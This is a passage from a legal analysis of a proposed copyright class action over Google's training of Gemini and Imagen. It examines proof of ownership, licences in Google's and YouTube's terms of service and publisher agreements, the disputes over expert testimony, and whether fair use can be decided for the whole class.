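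| Painter who kept the copyright but never registered the cover | Legal owner of the cover | Neither | None |
| Painter who sold the copyright for a flat fee or made the cover as work for hire | Nothing | Neither | None |

The court can decide whether Google is liable before the cartoonist and the publisher work out their shares of any award. Both belong to the class, and Google would owe one award for the book however they divided it. Their contract may say how to split money recovered from infringers. If it doesn't, the court would need a claims process like the one Judge Alsup planned.

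Ownership of the cover is harder to prove. The book's certificate might not show who owns it, so someone would have to find the painter's contract. Even a painter who owns and registered the cover might not get a separate award, because the Copyright Act counts all parts of a compilation as one work for statutory damages. Google could argue that this rule applies to a book and its cover.

### Google's attacks on the named plaintiffs

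Google says problems like these already affect the people who want to represent the class. At the February 2026 hearing, David Kramer raised four of them, according to Courthouse News Service:

- Andersen had a licence with the toy company Mattel for a children's book.
- Andersen had published her work on Twitter before registering it.
- Larson did not own the copyright in the cover of her graphic novel *Chiggers*.
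- Larson had mischaracterised her ownership of another title. When Google's lawyers questioned her under oath before the hearing, she admitted that it was a work for hire and that she did not own the copyright.

The Mattel licence matters mainly if it was exclusive, because a non-exclusive licence would leave Andersen as the owner. The Twitter posts could affect whether she registered in time, but they would not invalidate her registrations if she honestly believed that posting a drawing did not count as publishing it.

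Google's points about Larson are stronger. The cover of *Chiggers* could undermine her place in the Images Class if it is the picture she relies on, though she may still own the story and drawings inside. She probably has no claim over the work for hire. Under *Warren*, even royalties would not normally make her a beneficial owner.

In *Hanon v. Dataproducts* (1992), the Ninth Circuit said a plaintiff may fail the typicality condition if a defence unique to them threatens to become the focus of the case. But in its January 2026 filing, Google argued that the flaws in the named plaintiffs' claims "will equally arise" in an untold number of others. If that is true, Andersen and Larson are fairly typical. The alleged flaws hurt the plaintiffs more on predominance, because they give Google concrete examples of the separate questions a court might have to answer.

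Adequacy is a separate problem, since someone who owns none of the disputed works cannot represent the people who do. Judge Alsup could replace two authors with their companies because the companies were already plaintiffs. Adding a replacement would be harder here. According to Google (2026), the deadline for new parties had passed more than a year before the publishers tried to join in January 2026. But the plaintiffs could lose Larson and still have three authors for the Books Class and four artists for the Images Class.

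None of the eight is a publisher, although the class would include publishers. Jeff Gould, the lawyer for Hachette and Cengage, told Judge Lee that publishers had a larger stake and their own reproduction rights. Joseph Saveri replied that the authors already represented copyright owners adequately. Both groups would gain from proving that Google infringed, so their main conflict is over how to divide the money. Textbook authors have since alleged a separate conflict.

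Courthouse News Service reported no direct reply to Kramer's points about Andersen and Larson. The plaintiffs had argued generally in the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* that questions about beneficial ownership "do not make Plaintiffs' claims atypical" because every claim arises from the same copying. They said each of them owned the copyright in at least one work Google used, and they filed the registrations. That is a good answer to the point about Andersen's licence, but it doesn't answer the point about a title that Larson never owned.

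### Registration records or separate trials

The plaintiffs argue that they can prove ownership from registration records and that any remaining checks need not prevent certification. They cite *Olean*, in which the Ninth Circuit said common questions can predominate even if the court must try other important matters separately. They also rely on Judge Patel's decision to certify the *Napster* class despite the need for work-by-work proof.

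Ownership depends on who created a work and what contracts they signed, so the plaintiffs overstate their case when they write in their motion that each element of infringement "turns on Google's conduct". That is true only of copying. The better argument is that the presumption lets the court start with an owner for every work and hold a separate inquiry only where Google has evidence against that owner. Judge Alsup reasoned similarly when Anthropic objected to "Trial by Formula", in which a court examines a few claims and assumes the rest are the same. He said Anthropic would remain free to challenge individual claims.

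Google answers that the plaintiffs have the burden of showing how this would work. It says that Judge Lee invited them to explain how she could resolve ownership questions for the whole class, and that they did not.

Google also cites Hachette and Cengage's attempt to join the case. It said the "hand-picked" sample works in their proposed complaint had "obvious ownership problems", and the publishers had to file two more declarations to establish who owned them. This helps Google's argument, since large publishers should be able to choose books they clearly own. But Google made the claim while asking the publishers to pay its legal fees, and Judge Lee let them withdraw without deciding who owned the books.

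Doubts about a publisher's ownership also don't necessarily free Google from liability. Google argued that the publishers had no interest in the case because they don't own the authors' works, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Strike Back Against Google in Infringement Suit*. If so, the authors may own them, and authors can belong to the class too. In that case, Google would owe the same award to a different person. It would avoid paying only if nobody with a valid claim belonged to the class or if the true owner had given permission.

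Separate trials, Google's alternative, would not make ownership easier to prove. Each author would need the same certificate and contract, and would also have to prove again how Google copied books for training. There would be fewer ownership disputes mainly because most authors would never sue. Google can still fairly argue that it has a right to contest each claim, and that one judge could not hear many thousands of disputes.

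The answer therefore depends heavily on the number of real disputes, and neither side has published a good estimate. If the class had as many works as the *Bartz* settlement list, disputes over 1 per cent of them would require about 4,800 separate inquiries. Disputes over 0.1 per cent would require about 480, which a court could manage far more easily with a claims process. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Van v. LLR* (2023), Judge Lee may not refuse to certify a class on speculation alone, but Google has offered actual examples.

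The plaintiffs' preference for statutory damages should help them. In a note in New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law*, Chang (2025) argues that courts cannot certify most proposed AI copyright classes that seek actual damages, partly because each owner would have to show that a developer used their work. Statutory damages remove the need to prove each owner's loss, but not the questions of who owns a work and whether Google used it.

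### The fight over Google's experts

Google hired William Patry to explain why registration records are not enough to prove ownership. He was Google's senior copyright counsel for more than 17 years and now works at the law firm Quinn Emanuel, where he represents other technology companies in AI training cases. His report lists disputes over joint ownership, work for hire, transfers, inheritance and "orphan works" whose owners nobody can find. It also covers flawed registrations, especially those that include several works. Such flaws matter more for images than for books, since photographers often register hundreds of pictures together and may have published them on different dates.

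Google's other disputed expert, the economist Ryan Sullivan, writes about fair use, not ownership. The plaintiffs' economist, Michael Smith, says common evidence can show that Google harmed a market for licensing works. Sullivan responds that Smith's evidence describes individual deals whose results depended on the works involved.

On 30 December 2025, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lee to exclude both men's testimony. In the *Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude the Testimony of William Patry and Ryan Sullivan* (2025), they argued that Patry was giving legal opinions, had an interest in Google's success and had not studied any copyright records for his report. They accused Sullivan of assuming that training was fair use and of offering no economic analysis of his own.

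The plaintiffs also found an arithmetic error by Patry. He wrote that about 110 examiners handled 500,000 applications a year, or about 50,000 each, when the correct figure is about 4,500 each. Google blamed an extra zero and said the corrected figure was still far more than the 90 or so applications a patent examiner reviews. At 4,500 a year, an examiner working 2,000 hours would have about 27 minutes per application. That supports Patry's main point that examiners cannot investigate who really owns each work, although the plaintiffs say his source does not support the staffing figures.

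Mark Seeley, an expert for the plaintiffs, described the Copyright Office more favourably. Applicants must provide more than 30 pieces of information and certify that the information is accurate, and the Office corresponds with them about more than a fifth of applications. The plaintiffs say the process takes about two months. These checks can catch an incomplete form, but they are much less likely to reveal a private contract that contradicts the application.

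Google replied on 6 January that Patry was describing problems he had seen over 40 years, much as a doctor might describe patients, and was not telling the judge whether to certify a class. It said more than 500 federal court decisions had cited his writing on copyright, including his treatise *Patry on Copyright*. It also pointed out that the plaintiffs had chosen not to question him under oath. Google said the plaintiffs had quoted Sullivan selectively, leaving out his reference to the "potential applicability" of fair use. It argued that he didn't need a separate theory of market harm because his job was to test Smith's reasoning.

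Google has the better argument for letting Judge Lee consider both reports. She can ignore any passage in which Patry draws legal conclusions. His testimony is still weak evidence against certification, because he describes many possible problems with ownership without estimating how often they would affect this class. His former job at Google is a reason to give his opinions less weight, but it does not make his knowledge of copyright irrelevant.

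Judge Lee may not need to rule on the experts. In *Schneider et al v. YouTube, LLC et al*, Judge Donato refused to certify any of the four proposed classes and left undecided YouTube's request to strike two of the plaintiffs' experts. The posts on the Google case at Chat GPT Is Eating the World listed no decision on Patry or Sullivan as of 5 December 2026.

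## Did Google already have permission through its licences?

Google probably had permission for some uses of some works, but whether that permission covered AI training is much less clear. The company says it received many books and pictures under licences broad enough to cover training. The published terms of its consumer services are broad, but its agreements with publishers are mostly secret. Google has signed some licences that expressly cover AI, but the plaintiffs exclude those works from their proposed classes and say it had no AI licence for the rest. The dispute also affects class certification, because different owners may have agreed to different terms and some agreed to nothing.

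### Why licences matter twice

A licence is the copyright owner's permission to do something that copyright law reserves to the owner. If Google had a valid licence and stayed within it, the owner's infringement claim fails and the court does not need to consider fair use.

The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Great Minds v. Office Depot* (2019). Great Minds let schools copy its maths materials for non-commercial use, then sued Office Depot for making the schools' copies for a fee. Office Depot won because the schools' licence covered copying done on their behalf.

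In its January 2026 filing, Google said its use of training materials was legitimate "both as fair use and licensed as applicable". The phrase "as applicable" suggests that Google does not claim a licence for every work.

A partial defence like this can be a bigger obstacle to certifying a class than to winning any one claim. To apply it, a court may have to find out for each book which agreement covered the copy Google used, who accepted it, and whether that person had the right to give permission. In *Kihn v. Bill Graham Archives* (2022), a suit by musicians over concert recordings, the Ninth Circuit reversed class certification because "individual issues of license and consent would predominate". The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind Judge Lee, but the Ninth Circuit would also hear an appeal from her ruling.

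In their *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification*, the authors and artists overstate the law by calling it settled that affirmative defences cannot defeat certification. Under *Van v. LLR*, once a defendant offers evidence of a valid defence against some class members, the judge must ask whether the separate inquiries it requires would overwhelm the common questions. *Olean* supports the plaintiffs better, because the separate trials it allows can include some defences.

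### What people agree to when they upload work

Anyone who uploads a drawing to a Google service accepts the company's terms. The version that Google introduced on 1 March 2012 gave it a worldwide licence to "use, host, store, reproduce, modify" the content (Google, 2012). Google could use these rights only to run, promote and improve its services "and to develop new ones". The licence continued after a person stopped using the service.

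The words "develop new ones" help Google most, because Gemini is a new service and training it requires Google to reproduce content. The plaintiffs can answer that Google told users in the same document that "what belongs to you stays yours", and that its examples of changes to content were translations and adaptations that made the content work better with Google's services. An ordinary user in 2012 would have had little reason to expect a model that could produce competing pictures.

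The terms also changed over time. Under the version that took effect on 31 March 2020, Google could "host, reproduce, distribute, communicate and use" a person's content without paying for it (Google, 2020). The newer terms, as copied by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, let Google use content for "operating and improving the services", which includes "creating new features and functionalities" and using automated systems to analyse content. Google's terms have also listed developing new technologies and services as a permitted purpose.

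Google could argue that training is a form of automated analysis. But the licence's examples of such analysis are modest tasks such as filtering spam or noticing that some photographs belong in the same album. They somewhat support reading the licence as covering only software that runs the service, though a court could treat them as illustrations and give the general words their full meaning.

The general terms may not be the whole contract. The 2012 version stated that some services had terms or settings that narrowed the licence, and Google's *Privacy & Terms* (2017) referred users to "additional terms for particular Services". Google might therefore have different permissions for the same picture depending on which service it was uploaded to.

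### YouTube's broader licence

A video can contain a reading from a book or show an illustrator at work. Under YouTube's *Terms of Service*, uploaders grant the permissions set out in the agreement and promise not to infringe anyone else's rights.

YouTube's licence is less tied to a particular purpose than Google's general one. It covers use "in connection with the Service and YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business", according to ConductAtlas's copy of the terms. YouTube may also transfer or sublicense these rights, which helps Google explain how permission given to YouTube could reach Gemini's developers. An older version had nearly the same business clause, according to *Clause 24*, a guide from the Kernochan Center at Columbia Law School.

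Judge Donato has already enforced YouTube's terms against a copyright owner. In *Schneider et al v. YouTube, LLC et al*, he found that Maria Schneider had opened a YouTube account in 2012 and that she, or people acting with her permission, had uploaded at least 15 of the works in the case. He ruled for YouTube on her direct infringement claims over those works. He also threw out claims over 121 videos because she had known about them for more than a year, the time limit for suing under YouTube's terms.

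The ruling in Schneider's case is good authority that clicking "agree" creates a real copyright licence. It doesn't settle whether the licence covers AI training, because Schneider was complaining about videos on YouTube itself. Google might argue that the one-year limit bars claims by class members with YouTube accounts, but a claim about training Gemini is less closely related to the video service than Schneider's was.

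### Books supplied by publishers

Publishers send Google complete books so it can sell them on Play Books or let people search them in Google Books. A complete file is much more useful for training than scattered extracts from web pages. But permission to sell a novel or show a few lines of it does not automatically include permission to train a model on all of it.

The publishers suing Google in New York allege that it trained Gemini on works supplied for Google Books, Play Books and its academic search engine, Google Scholar, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*. They say their permission for Google Books covered a search service that showed short extracts and bibliographic details, as 钟 (2026) reported in *Google再遭出版商集体诉讼*. They argue that Google exceeded that permission by using the full copies for training.

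No court has ruled on these allegations. Still, Hachette and Cengage signed agreements with Google and know what they contain, so their claim deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But they also have a strong interest in reading those agreements narrowly.

The California plaintiffs may be relying on the same channels, but they black out the names of Google's main sources. They write that without the lawsuit, some unnamed people or companies "may be in the dark about whether it is happening at all". This could describe publishers who supplied books for another purpose.

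If thousands of small publishers accepted one standard contract, Judge Lee could interpret it once for all of them. But large publishers may have negotiated their own terms, and the judge might have to interpret each of those contracts separately.

### Pages that Google crawled

Google's claim to a licence is weakest for web pages that its software copied. An illustrator with a personal website may have no Google account and may never have accepted Google's terms. Bloomberg Law reported that Google discussed licences connected with its search engine at the February 2026 hearing, but the public reports don't explain how those licences would cover the pages of people who never signed up.

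Google could argue that a person who leaves a page open to search engines gives permission by conduct. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a federal court in Nevada accepted a version of this argument. Blake Field had posted his writing online and sued Google for showing stored copies of the pages. The court found that he had given an implied licence because he knew a simple tag would have prevented this and chose not to use it.

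*Field* is a poor match for AI training. Field knew what Google did with his pages and how to prevent it. Google did not offer website owners a setting to keep their pages out of Bard's training until September 2023, long after it had trained LaMDA and PaLM, so owners could not have used one to refuse that earlier training. An implied licence also depends on what each owner knew and did, so even if the argument worked, it would add to the questions the court must decide owner by owner.

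The licence question is simpler for books from pirate sites, because the sites' operators do not own the books and cannot license them to Google. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the class in *Bartz* was based on downloads from pirate libraries, so Judge Alsup did not have to examine agreements like Google's.

### The plaintiffs' answer

The plaintiffs say there is "no license for AI use" for the works in the proposed classes. They argue that Google had one policy of copying works without permission to train its models, so whether it obtained permission is a question common to the class.

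They support this with testimony from Price, who answered questions on behalf of Google as a company. They black out that testimony and the passages about what Google knew and failed to do, so the public can see the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions help the plaintiffs somewhat. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), the court said that courts assume a copyright licence prohibits any use it does not authorise. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), it held that a licence to use a song in a film and show that film on television did not cover home videocassettes, partly because home video players were unknown when the parties signed. The plaintiffs can argue that training a large AI model was similarly unforeseen. But the licence in *Cohen* named a particular medium, while Google's terms describe broad purposes, and a licence to "develop new" services doesn't have to name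 each one.

The plaintiffs also point to licences Google signed that expressly cover its "artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies". Their account of Google's licensing decisions begins in July 2023 and is almost entirely redacted, including what they think these licences prove. In the public text, they say only that Google chose not to pay class members because it would have cost too much. A natural inference is that Google needed permission for AI training, since it would have had less reason to sign new licences if its older agreements already allowed such training.

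The express licences are useful evidence, but companies often pay for permission they think they may not need, because a new agreement can avoid a lawsuit or provide better data. The plaintiffs' point would be much stronger if Google had bought AI rights from publishers whose books it already held under the older agreements. Their public motion doesn't show whether it did.

Excluding works covered by these licences from the proposed classes removes the easiest cases for Google. Most of those works should be identifiable from a list of the agreements. The harder disputes stay in the classes, because Google's main argument is about agreements that do not mention AI.

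The plaintiffs cite *Flo & Eddie v. Sirius XM* (2015), which shows how much easier certification is when nobody claims permission. The judge certified a class of owners of old recordings after Sirius admitted using the recordings without seeking licences. In *Schneider*, Judge Donato distinguished the case because of that admission. He also distinguished *Napster*, because the owners in that class had used a single agent to license their music.

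### The exchange at the hearing

David Kramer told Judge Lee in February 2026 that Google's licences allowed it to use uploaded work to develop and improve its services. Courthouse News Service reported that he admitted the language was sweeping but said it was clear and that Google did not have to ask for consent again. The judge said that reading the language had "set me on my heels".

She was evidently surprised by how much the terms allowed. This could lead her to doubt that users agreed to AI training or to take the licence defence more seriously, but she did not say which.

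Kramer also argued that courts could hear disputes over permission one at a time. This fits poorly with his claim that the language is clear, because if millions of people accepted the same clear words, a court can decide what they mean for everyone at once. His better point is that somebody would still have to work out who accepted them.

Lesley Weaver described the class as owners who had uploaded work to Google, which made that point harder to avoid. Under that description, the terms of service could matter to every member, but the written definition also covers works that Google took from the web.

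Google told the judge that it had acquired the books and images legitimately, according to *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case* (Miller, 2026). The judge asked both sides whether she could certify several classes given the licensing problems. The plaintiffs' subclasses might partly address these problems, since books from the same source may share one type of agreement. The plaintiffs have not proposed similar subclasses for images.

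Kramer gave the example of Sarah Andersen, who he said had uploaded illustrations to Google. That helps Google if it used those files and its terms cover training. But if her licence with Mattel was exclusive and came before the upload, she may no longer have had the right to license those drawings to Google.

### An author and an illustrator

Suppose a novelist who never deals with Google gives a publisher the exclusive right to publish a book in return for royalties. The publisher sends the file to Google to sell on Play Books, and Google trains Gemini on it.

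If the publisher's agreement with Google covers only sales and previews, the licence defence fails. A court could reach the same conclusion for every book supplied under the same contract.

If the agreement does cover training, the court must then examine the novelist's contract with the publisher, because the publisher could not give Google rights it did not have. A New York judge found in 2001, in Random House's dispute with the e-book company Rosetta Books, that contracts to publish several novels "in book form" probably did not include e-books. An old publishing contract may not mention AI either. The Ninth Circuit also held in *Gardner v. Nike* (2002) that the holder of an exclusive licence cannot transfer it without the owner's consent, so the court would have to check whether the novelist had agreed to let the publisher pass on its rights.

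Schneider's case shows how long this can take. In 2008 she appointed a company to manage her music. That company handed its duties to another, which gave YouTube a broad licence in 2014. Schneider said she knew nothing about it, although her contract required her written approval for any licence. YouTube produced emails and royalty records to show that she did know.

This licence dispute concerned one composer, Schneider. Judge Donato had to decide whether the approval clause was a condition, so that breaking it voided the licence, or a promise, so that breaking it only let Schneider sue her manager. He decided it was a promise but left other disputes about the chain of contracts to a jury.

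According to PayAuthors, Google also argued in October 2026 that the seven textbook authors' own account of their field supported its view that licensing must be proved separately for each work.

Suppose the illustrator posts a drawing on her own website, and a stranger uploads a copy to a Google service after agreeing to its terms. Google later uses that copy to train Imagen. The stranger had no rights in the drawing and so could not give Google any. Google's honest belief that the upload was lawful would not give it permission either, and a company can infringe copyright without intending to.

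A court could apply that rule to every unauthorised upload, but it would still need to know which uploads were unauthorised. The account that uploaded a drawing might belong to the illustrator's gallery, which had her permission. Or she might have uploaded the same drawing herself a year earlier, in which case Google would argue that its licence covered the drawing, and she would reply that it covered only the file she had supplied.

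The burden of proof helps her because Google generally has to prove that a licence exists, although an owner who accepts that there was one may have to prove that Google went beyond it. If Google cannot use its records to connect the training copy to an account, it will struggle to show that anyone licensed that copy. Google has said it kept no list of individual works, which makes the class harder to identify but may also make this defence harder to prove.

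### What one ruling could settle

| How the work reached Google | What a court could decide for everyone | What could differ from work to work |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to Google's services | Whether each version of the standard terms covers training | Who uploaded the work, when, and with what rights |
| YouTube videos | Whether the licence for YouTube's and its affiliates' business extends to AI models | Whether the owner or an agent uploaded the video |
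| Publishers' files | Whether a standard agreement covers training | Negotiated terms and the author's own contract |
| Crawled pages | Whether leaving a page open to search can amount to permission | What the owner knew and which settings the site used |
| Pirate sites | Whether a pirate can license a book | Whether the owner also gave Google a licence by another route |

The answers in the middle column would affect how much work remains. If Judge Lee decided that the standard terms do not cover training, nobody would need to trace who had accepted them. If she decided that they do, Google would defeat some claims, but the court would have to determine who had uploaded their own work.

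She cannot assume that the plaintiffs will win on the meaning of the terms. She could certify that question alone, using the plaintiffs' fallback request for a class limited to particular issues. Judge Donato refused a similar request in *Schneider* because the plaintiffs had not explained how it would advance the case. The plaintiffs in the Gemini case could give a better explanation, since a ruling in their favour on a few standard contracts could resolve a large share of the licence disputes, though not those over contracts that publishers negotiated individually.

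## Can fair use be decided for the whole class at once?

A court could probably decide most of the fair use defence for the whole class at once, but market harm may vary too much between works to be decided that way. Google copied every book and picture for much the same reason, so the same evidence can show its purpose for all of them. But AI-written romance novels might reduce a romance novelist's sales without affecting those of a geology textbook. The plaintiffs' experts concentrate on lost licence fees, which are easier to prove for the whole class, but two judges in Judge Lee's district have refused to count that kind of harm.

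### What Judge Lee has to decide now

Judge Lee has to decide whether common proof could answer, for the whole class, whether training Gemini on copyrighted work is fair use. She does not have to answer that question yet. In *Amgen v. Connecticut Retirement Plans* (2013), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs seeking a class must show that common questions predominate, but need not show that they will win on those questions.

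A strong fair use defence is no reason to refuse to certify a class, since a judgment for Google would bind everyone who stayed in it.

Although Google has to prove fair use at trial, the plaintiffs have to show now that the defence can be decided for the whole class. The *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification* quotes Judge Alsup's view that fair use would be "susceptible to treatment by common evidence and common methods". This gives the plaintiffs only modest support, because Alsup had already ruled on fair use in the Anthropic case when he wrote it, and so had much less of the defence left to consider than Judge Lee does.

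The Google Books case may help the plaintiffs more. Google argued there that a court could not decide fair use without assessing the factors for individual books, but it also asked Judge Chin to rule on the whole project at once. He did, and ruled in Google's favour. He noted that most of the books were non-fiction and weighed the factors once. But Google Books showed readers only short extracts, so its effect on sales was likely to be similar for each book. Gemini can write new text that competes with some books much more than others.

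As a fallback, the plaintiffs ask for a class limited to particular issues, and they mention "the elements of the copyright claim". Fair use is a defence, not an element. If Judge Lee certified such a class, she would have to decide whether to include fair use among the issues, because a ruling that Google copied the works would settle little while the main defence was undecided.

### How courts have ruled on training

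In June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled separately on each use of Anthropic's copies, which Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called a "somewhat nuanced path". He found the training highly transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose instead of replacing the originals, and held that it was fair use. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought, since it destroyed the paper copies and kept one digital copy of each. But he held that Anthropic could not build a permanent library from pirated files.

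Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later but was much less sure that training is generally lawful. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative and said the thirteen authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had almost no evidence of it. He wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances and that these authors had made the wrong arguments.

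The authors suing Meta asked the judge in June 2026 for permission to appeal, citing differing rulings on a new question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. They need permission because part of their case is still before him. No decision on the request had been reported by 5 December 2026.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by contrast, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled on fair use once for 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court decisions on its Westlaw service. Ross had trained a legal search engine on memos that a contractor wrote with the help of headnotes. Bibas first compared headnotes and memos individually to decide which headnotes Ross had copied. According to the law firm FKKS, he observed that a memo could look "more like a headnote" than like the court decision it described.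 However, one company owned all the headnotes, and they were all the same kind of work.

The Third Circuit upheld his ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that this was the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

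In Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen criticised the decision partly over merger, the rule that copyright does not protect an idea that people can express in only a few ways. That objection matters little for novels and paintings. A bigger limit on the case is that Ross's product found existing court decisions and wrote nothing new. The judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

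| | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (trial ruling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works copied | Books | Books | Headnotes |
| Was the training fair? | Yes | Yes, on the evidence these authors offered | No, upheld on appeal |
| Pirated sources | Judged separately from training | Judged together with training | Not an issue |
| Lost fees for AI licences | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
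| Competition from new AI works | Not counted | Could defeat fair use if proved | Not an issue |

None of these decisions binds Judge Lee, and the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on fair use in generative AI training. Two more rulings may come soon. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is considering summary judgment in the combined cases against OpenAI. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group whose members include Google, called this the "latest and most important opportunity" to resolve the fair use question.

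The other is in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, a suit by authors against the AI developer MosaicML and its owner, Databricks. Judge Charles Breyer, who sits on the same court as Judge Lee, was due to hear the companies' request for summary judgment on 30 October, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026). No decision had been reported in either case by 5 December.

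### Purpose of the use

The plaintiffs argue that every fair use factor depends on Google's conduct, its products and the general effect on the market. Their argument is most convincing for purpose, because Google put the works through the same stages to develop commercial models, and its internal documents can show why it did so.

The plaintiffs say Google copied the works to avoid paying for them, and compare it to people who downloaded songs through Napster and similar services. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit rejected fair use for Napster's users. The comparison is poor, since those users wanted to listen to the songs, while Google wanted text and pictures to adjust a model's parameters. The plaintiffs also accuse Google of bad faith for avoiding licences, though in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith matters to fair use at all. These weaknesses hurt the plaintiffs'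 case on the merits but do not count against a class, because the arguments succeed or fail for every member alike.

Purpose could still vary between kinds of work. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court asked whether a use shared the original's purpose. Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and the Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as licensing the photograph.

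An illustrator could argue that Imagen makes pictures for the customers who used to hire illustrators. A textbook author could cite *Ross* and argue that students ask Gemini to explain what they once looked up in textbooks. A poet would find it harder to argue that Gemini replaces their work. Judge Lee could address much of this variation by deciding fair use separately for books and images, and perhaps for textbooks.

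The stages of development raise a smaller problem. A court might excuse copying to pretrain a model but not copying to build a collection that Google kept for other projects. It could rule on each stage for the whole class if someone could tell which works Google used at each stage.

### Nature of the work

Copyright law protects creative work more strongly than factual work, so this factor varies most obviously across the class. A fantasy novel is more creative than an algebra textbook. Photographs range from staged portraits to plain pictures of products.

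The plaintiffs barely address how creative the works are. They write that books and images are "squarely within the confines of copyright subject matter", which establishes only that copyright covers them.

The variation probably won't matter much, because courts give this factor little weight. The Second Circuit said in the Google Books case that the factor had rarely played a significant role. Judge Bibas found that both this factor and the amount copied favoured Ross, but still rejected fair use, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

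Judge Lee could also group the books by type. Publishers give most books subject codes, which would separate fiction from textbooks and other non-fiction without anyone having to read the books. Images have no such codes, so a person or software might have to sort them one by one.

Courts also protect unpublished work more strongly. That should cause little trouble here, because the class definition measures its registration limits from the date of publication.

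### Amount copied

The plaintiffs say common evidence will show how much of each work Google took. They redacted the details but cite *Hustler Magazine v. Moral Majority* (1986), in which the Ninth Circuit said that copying a whole work counts against fair use. Copying whole works doesn't always rule out fair use, though. Google won the Google Books case even though it had scanned entire books, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria accepted that a developer could reasonably need whole books for training.

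Google may not have copied every book in full, however. A file from a publisher normally contains the complete text, but a web crawler might find only a sample chapter on an author's site or a long quotation in a review. The definition of the Books Class doesn't specify how much of a book Google must have copied. Judge Lee could solve this by limiting the class to books that Google copied completely or almost completely. The experts would then have to find each book in the data and also measure how much of it is there.

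Courts also consider how much of a work reaches the public. In *Kadrey*, even tests designed to make Meta's model repeat the authors' books produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. But models memorise some works, especially famous ones that occur many times in the training data, much better than others. If the plaintiffs relied on Gemini's ability to repeat their books, they might have to test each book separately.

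So far the plaintiffs have avoided this by concentrating on the copies Google made during development. That fits the advice of Nguyen and Porter, who think claims over training suit class actions well but expect claims over a model's output to need more individual proof.

The plaintiffs accuse Google of investing "significant resources to disguise its unlawful acts", but they black out the details of what it did. They may mean filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. If so, the evidence could also help Google, since Judge Alsup noted that Anthropic's filters kept infringing copies from reaching users.

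### Market harm through lost licence fees

AI training can harm the market for copyright owners' work in three ways. A model might give readers copies of the work, AI companies might use the work without paying for a licence, or the model might produce new works that compete with the original. The plaintiffs' public evidence is mainly about licences.

The plaintiffs' economist, Michael Smith, relies on Google's internal analyses to say that "common evidence shows functional licensing markets operate". The plaintiffs use his report to argue that Google "artificially depressed the potential marketplace" for everyone in the class by taking works for free.

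The plaintiffs cite Victoria Furniss, another of their experts, who describes industry practice, for the claim that companies have recognised the commercial value of copyrighted material for AI training. They black out how the companies did so, but they cite some of the same paragraphs when discussing Google's own AI licences, so her evidence probably includes signed deals. The public versions give no prices or volumes that could be used to judge the size of the market.

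Google's economist, Ryan Sullivan, objects that Smith describes individual deals. He also calls Smith's reasoning circular, because if training is fair use, Google owes no licence fee and an unpaid fee is not a loss. Google adds that Smith assumed throughout that its use was "unauthorized" and "illegitimate".

In the *Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude the Testimony of William Patry and Ryan Sullivan*, the plaintiffs reply that Smith's market analysis does not depend on whether Google infringed. They also say Sullivan never explains how the evidence of market harm would differ from one plaintiff to another. Google answers that reports on the merits were not yet due.

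Sullivan is right that deals differ. A stock photo agency has long sold licences, while an amateur photographer with one registered picture may never have sold one. But AI companies often license books in bulk, which makes the individual title less important. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI licence, and this supports Smith because the price was the same however well the book sold. The offer covered only selected non-fiction, though, and authors could refuse it, so it is weak evidence of a market for every novel.

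The legal objection, that counting lost licensing fees is circular, is more dangerous to the plaintiffs. An owner can always say that a copier should have paid, so courts count these fees only in some markets. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted them for photocopied journal articles because companies already had a workable way to buy permission. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost fees for AI training.

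Judge Lisa Cisneros, a magistrate judge in the same district, disagreed with them two weeks after the *Kadrey* ruling. *Gen AI Class Action Key Decisions and Trends in 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that she ordered an AI developer to hand over documents about licensing books for training. She found no controlling authority that made such evidence irrelevant. She ruled only on evidence, so her order shows that the question is open but not that the plaintiffs would win it.

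The same argument is under way in the OpenAI cases. The law professor Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that nobody could license content at the scale of the internet. He adds that the licences companies sign do not establish a broader market, because companies may sign them to gain access to data or avoid lawsuits. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, says robust markets for AI training licences already exist.

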